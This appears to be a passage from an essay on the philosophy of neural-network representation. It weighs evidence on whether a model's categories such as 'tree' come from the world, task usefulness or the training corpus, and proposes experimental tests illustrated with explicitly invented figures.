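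An object's length may be a more lasting obstacle than its invisibility. A network has limited capacity, so its objects must be much shorter than the data they summarise, but in a large model even a short rule could contain a million numbers. Given enough years, a person could apply such a rule with pencil and paper and still never see what the cases had in common. An unlearnable object seems most likely to take this form. A category that matched "tree" except for a few species left out for no reason would be learnable, since anyone could memorise the exceptions.

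## What evidence would separate natural kinds from useful or corpus-made categories?

Before we can ask where a model's "tree" category came from, we have to know that some internal state stands for trees. This is hard to establish because a state that responds to trees nearly always responds to other things too.

### Trees, or trees and telegraph poles?

Suppose a network that processes street photographs has an internal state that is active for every tree and also for every telegraph pole. The state might stand for trees, in which case the network mistakes poles for trees, or it might stand for "tree or pole", in which case the network has made no mistake. The same photographs activate the state either way, so we can't use them to determine which description is right.

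Jerry Fodor raised this puzzle in 1984. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem because the rival content is a disjunction, such as "dog or fox." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who takes a fox for a dog in poor light. If a mental state stands for whatever causes it, then this one stands for foxes as well as dogs, so the person was right and the theory cannot account for error.

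Counting only what causes the state in good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view, doesn't settle what the state stands for. It might then stand for dogs-in-daylight instead of dogs. Even in perfect light, the image on the person's retina also causes the state, so the restriction doesn't explain why the state isn't about retinal images. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

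Measuring information doesn't help. The information that a state $h$ carries about a property $Z$ is the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the property:

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

In an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 500 show trees, 20 show poles and 480 show neither. The state is active for the 520 with a tree or a pole. It carries about 0.88 bits of information about whether a photograph shows a tree, and about 1.00 bits about whether it shows a tree or a pole. "Tree or pole" scores higher because we built it by adding whatever else the state responded to. A researcher who always chose the content with the highest score would never identify a network's mistakes.

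*Use and usability* makes a similar point about people who wear prisms that shift what they see. At first they reach to the wrong side of an object, but their visual states carry as much information about it as anyone else's. The amount of information is therefore no reason to call those states wrong.

### What is the state for?

One influential view is that a state's content depends on its function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump, and a state can likewise have the function of indicating trees even when it fails to indicate them.

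Fred Dretske thought that a state gets the function of indicating something when evolution or learning recruits it because it indicates that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a difficulty that Dretske himself noticed. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down to the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. A bar magnet can draw them upward, which kills them. If the function of their magnets is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, the magnets have gone wrong, but if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly. Similarly, training might have kept a "tree" state in a model because it indicated trees, or because it indicated tall vertical edges.

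Dretske's solution requires that the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. A state that responds to silhouettes, close-ups of bark and bare winter branches is hard to describe as about any one of these cues. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which leaves a finite list of cues that the state could be about. The objection applies especially well to networks, since their weights usually stop changing when training ends.

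Ruth Millikan looks instead at the parts of a system that use the state, which she calls its consumers. A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan holds that the frog's visual state stands for food, because the prey-catching system helped the frog's ancestors only when food was there. Critics reply that this makes the state's content too specific. The system also failed to help when the fly carried an infection or a crow was nearby, so by the same reasoning the state would stand for uninfected food with no crow nearby, which seems wrong.

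Nicholas Shea discusses a cell in a rat's brain that fires at a place from which the rat has learned to reach food. Its firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor there and a certain arrangement of visible features. On Shea's theory, the cell represents the thing whose correlation with its firing most directly explains the rat's success. Here that is the place, because the rat finds food by setting off from the right place, and the dot adds nothing to that explanation.

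Shea's version suits networks better than older versions, which tie functions to evolutionary history. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the difference with Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman has no history, so on the older versions his thoughts are about nothing. Shea agrees that his thoughts have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as he learns from feedback. A network could acquire content through training in the same way.

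If the state that responds to trees and poles belongs to a program that counts trees for a city survey, each pole adds a false tree to the count, so the state misrepresents the pole. In a drone that has to avoid collisions, an identical state helps as much with poles as with trees, so it probably represents tall obstacles. What the state represents therefore depends partly on what it is useful for, even before we ask where the category came from.

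### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding turns ideas like these into experiments on language models. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

Harding tests for information with a probe. A probe's average loss, in bits, can't be lower than $H(Z\mid h)$, the uncertainty about the label $Z$ that remains once the activations $h$ are known. If half the sentences in a collection are about trees and a probe's average loss is 0.3 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.7 bits about whether a sentence is about trees.

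To test for use, a researcher alters an activation $h$ so that it carries less information about trees and stays the same in other respects. Since nobody knows how the later layers read the information, Harding requires the alteration $a$ to make every plausible tree probe $g_Z$ less certain, and to leave the answers of probes $g_Y$ for other properties almost unchanged:

$$H(g_Z(a(h)))>H(g_Z(h)),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big)\approx 0$$

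$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The model's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding gives a referee's example in which a model has to choose the verb after "the man with the children". If removing the information about singular and plural changes its prediction from 99 per cent "is" to an even split between "is" and "are", the model was using that information. A switch from "is" to "was" would also be a mistake, but would suggest that the alteration had damaged something else.

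The test for misrepresentation corrects an activation on an input the model got wrong. Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing only the activation, so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

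The same correction distinguishes the two street programs. When the state is active for a pole, a researcher can change it to "no tree" and leave everything else alone. This would improve the city's count but send the drone into the pole. Harding's method therefore gives different answers about identical states, as the function-based theories say it should. The method works only if a researcher can change "tree" without changing "pole". When two properties are too closely linked to be changed separately, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the model represents.

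Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers similar conditions but ties representation to reliable behaviour instead of success. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map is still of Toronto. This seems right, and it matters for networks because a state could stand for trees even in a model that uses it badly.

### Trees, or text about trees?

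A language model's task is to predict words, so it is not obvious that it can be wrong about trees. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a model that predicts the next token well isn't misrepresenting anything by its own standards.

That may be true on average, but not for every sentence. Suppose a text reads "The old pine by the lane needed replacing, so the engineers moved its", and the next word is "wires". A model whose "tree" state is active might predict "branches". If changing the state to "pole" improves the prediction, the "tree" state was wrong by the standard the model was trained on, which is predicting the next word.

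Researchers disagree about whether a model represents the world or only what people write about it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris is the capital. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires that a system's operations depend on what a state is about, and not just on its place among patterns of words. Harding avoids the dispute by defining representation relative to a chosen task, and Yetman stays neutral. When a description of an oak is true, representing the oak and representing what people write about it lead to the same predictions. The predictions differ when the text is false or leaves something out, and those are also the cases where a category that comes from the world should differ from one that comes from the corpus.

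### Why alignment can't settle it

Landau and Keren apply the disjunction problem to the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Suppose two networks both group poles with trees. Both may represent trees and mistake poles for them, or both may represent tall wooden things and correctly include poles. The networks can be perfectly similar in either case. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to find out what the shared structures do in each network.

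This is a good argument against inferring content from alignment, but a failure of alignment can still suggest that content differs. If one network groups poles with trees and another keeps them apart, their states probably don't have the same content.

Landau and Keren's use of the study by Gröger and colleagues is less convincing. They suggest that its findings about chance similarity are a practical example of the disjunction problem. But correcting for chance, as Gröger and colleagues did, can't show whether a state stands for trees alone or for both trees and poles, because that ambiguity remains even when two networks match perfectly and the match isn't due to chance.

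### Five tests

A state could meet all of Harding's criteria for representing trees whichever of the three sources it came from. To tell the sources apart, we need situations in which they would produce different results.

| Test | If the category comes from the world | If it comes from usefulness | If it comes from the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the language, keep the world | It stays the same | It stays while the task stays | It follows the new language's words |
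| Change the task, keep the data | It stays the same | It changes with the task | It stays the same |
| Change the sensors | It returns if they pick up the same regularities | It returns if the task needs it | It disappears without human words |
| Predict properties absent from training | It helps with many | It helps with those related to the task | It helps no more than an arbitrary grouping |
| Compare borderline cases | Scores follow the plants' measurements | Scores follow the task | Scores follow the language |

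These predictions are for pure cases. A network may lack "tree" only because its task doesn't involve plants, so a missing category is weaker evidence than one that appears where nobody expected it.

### Rewriting the training data

The easiest way to change the language without changing the world it describes would be to edit a corpus, for example by replacing "tree" and "pylon" with "treelon" throughout. The text would still record that some treelons grow leaves and others carry cables. Suppose half of the treelons are trees and half are pylons, and the next word is "leaves" 40 per cent of the time when "treelon" means a tree and never when it means a pylon. A model that can't distinguish the two should give "leaves" a probability of 20 per cent, so its uncertainty about whether that word comes next is 0.72 bits, compared with an average of 0.49 bits for a model that can.

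Training would therefore reward a model for separating trees from pylons even though they share a word. If the later layers did separate them, the reason couldn't be that trees have their own word. If they didn't, the original category depended heavily on the word. But the edit doesn't change the surrounding sentences, so the result couldn't show that the model's "tree" category is independent of how people write.

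Experiments with altered pictures use the same logic. In Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled photographs, for instance, visible patterns conflict with invisible ones. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) used drawings of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. In one version, each class was also assigned a colour, which appeared in 90, 99 or 100 per cent of its pictures, or only as often as chance.

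If colour gives the right answer for 90 per cent of pictures, a network that relies on colour alone will get one in ten wrong. Training on those errors pushes it to learn the shapes, which wouldn't happen if colour were right 100 per cent of the time. Lovering and Pavlick tested what the networks had learned with sets of pictures that differed only in a defining property, such as layout. Without the misleading colours, the networks relied on the right properties very consistently. A researcher could vary a corpus in the same gradual way, for example by controlling how often the word "tree" appears in passages about trees.

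The networks did worse on a test in which Lovering and Pavlick removed a property from the activations and checked whether the predictions changed accordingly. The removal method may partly explain this result. It deletes directions that separate examples with the property from examples without it, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report Harding's argument that this can't distinguish the intended property from one that merely accompanies it. Lovering and Pavlick also think better tools might eliminate the difference.

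### New tasks, new sensors, new properties

An engineer could vary the task but not the data by training two networks on the same drone footage, one to steer the drone and one to predict the next frame. If only the steering network grouped trees with pylons, the grouping would have come from its task. The closest experiment is the 2023 follow-up on invisible image patterns, in which the patterns were of little use to networks that had not learned by labelling pictures. By this test, the patterns look like useful categories rather than natural ones.

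Every network is trained on some task, and predicting the next frame is also a task, so the test needs many unrelated tasks rather than just two.

Comparing image networks with language models changes the type of data, but both types come from people. The protein model ESM-2 is a better example because it learned only from chains of amino acids, and its features still matched some of biologists' categories. A category can also disappear because the new data doesn't capture it, as "tree" might in a network trained on plant DNA.

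ESM-2 also comes closest to the test with unseen properties, since its activations carry some information about the folded shapes of proteins, which it was never given. A similar test for trees would need a property that is typical of trees but not of plants in general. Roots wouldn't work, because any plant category would be enough to predict them.

One could remove every sentence that mentions both hornbeams and growth rings from the training data, then test whether the model predicts that hornbeams have rings. But the model might still learn this from sentences about hardwoods or carpentry. A safer test would use a measurement that nobody had made before training ended, such as how much each of 200 plants muffles traffic noise. If the model's "tree" category predicted the results better than "plant" did, and better than random groups of the same size, that would be evidence for the category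 that no text had supplied directly.

### Palms, saplings and logs

The sceptic in the forum exchange predicted that networks would disagree about borderline trees. The pattern of disagreement can show where a category's boundary comes from, though disagreement alone is weak evidence.

Suppose the nearest word to "tree" covers palms in language A but not in language B. For each language, engineers train one network to predict shade and another to predict timber yields. They train a probe only on clear cases, such as oaks and daisies, so that its training labels don't reflect anyone's opinion about palms. They use the probe to score four things from 0 (not a tree) to 100 (a tree). All the numbers are invented.

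| | A, shade | A, timber | B, shade | B, timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak | 98 | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| palm | 82 | 78 | 31 | 29 |
| log | 12 | 75 | 8 | 71 |
| sapling | 52 | 48 | 47 | 53 |

Averaging the palm's two scores for each language gives 80 for A and 30 for B, a difference of 50 points. Averaging by task gives 56.5 for shade and 53.5 for timber, a difference of 3. For the log, the languages differ by 4 points and the tasks by 63. If retraining a network from a new random start typically shifts a score by about 5 points, only the 50 and the 63 need explaining, so the palm's place in the category depends on the language and the log's depends on the task.

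All four networks give the sapling a score of about 50, or halfway, as we would expect if trees form a cluster and a sapling has only some of the cluster's properties. To confirm this, the engineers would need to test saplings of many heights and check that the scores rise with height and stiffness in the same way in all four networks.

Shani and colleagues' study of typical category members, such as robins among birds, loosely resembles this test. But it compared models with people, and most of its models were trained on the same few languages and the same kind of task, so it can't distinguish the influences that the invented table separates.

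### One category, three sources

In the invented table, one category has a core that every network shares, a boundary that comes from language and another that comes from the task. Real categories are probably mixed in the same way. The largest obstacle to all five tests is that human words already track real structure. Natural structure, language and the task would each lead a network to group an oak with other trees, so the networks' agreement about oaks in the table could come from any of them. Even two unrelated languages aren't independent evidence, because their speakers have the same kind of eyes and share practical needs such as firewood.

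Cases where people's labels conflict with their observations can help separate these categories. European writers long called whales fish, while also reporting that whales breathe air and suckle their young. One could train a language model only on texts from that period and compare its representations of whales with those of other animals. If whales were close to seals and cattle in the later layers, the recorded properties would have shaped the grouping more than the usual label did. If whales were close to fish, the cause would be less clear, because the label, their fins and life in the sea, or fishermen's practical reasons for grouping them with cod could each explain the result.

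It is often best to ask which part of a category comes from which source. Williams and colleagues make a related argument about the search for one correct way to divide up a network. Scientists routinely use several divisions for different purposes, they argue, and researchers should judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention. That is sensible advice for explaining a network, but a category's origin doesn't depend on the researcher's purpose. For example, whether the palm's score changes when the language changes is a fact about how the networks learn.

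### Putting a vibe through the tests

The language test doesn't work for "cosy" as applied to cafés. One could compare models trained on Danish and English reviews, since Danish has "hygge", which covers something similar. But people who talk about hygge also furnish cafés with it in mind, so changing the language also changes the cafés being reviewed. A researcher could avoid this by deleting "cosy" and its synonyms from a corpus and checking whether reviews of cosy cafés still cluster.

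Researchers could train two networks on the same photographs of cafés, one to predict prices and the other to predict how long customers stay. If both grouped the cafés by mood, the grouping would not depend on either task alone. They could also vary the sensors, training one network only on sound recordings of the cafés and another only on photographs. If both grouped the cafés the same way, that would be good evidence that the vibe is a pattern in the cafés and not just in their reviews.

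A vibe can also predict properties that a network never saw, such as the typeface on a menu. Correct predictions would show that the vibe is more than a label, though the mechanism behind it would still be social.

The test with borderline cases is the one that researchers can't fully apply to vibes. They can measure a sapling's height and stiffness without relying on anyone's opinion, but the only standard for whether a café is halfway to cosy is people's judgement, and people disagree, as the raters in the Vibe Space study often did. If two networks gave a café different scores, one of them might be wrong, or they might have learned two different vibes. This is the disjunction problem again, and looking at a state's function doesn't easily solve it. If a music service used its "chill" state to keep people listening, the state would stand for whatever keeps them listening, which may include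 songs that nobody would call chill.
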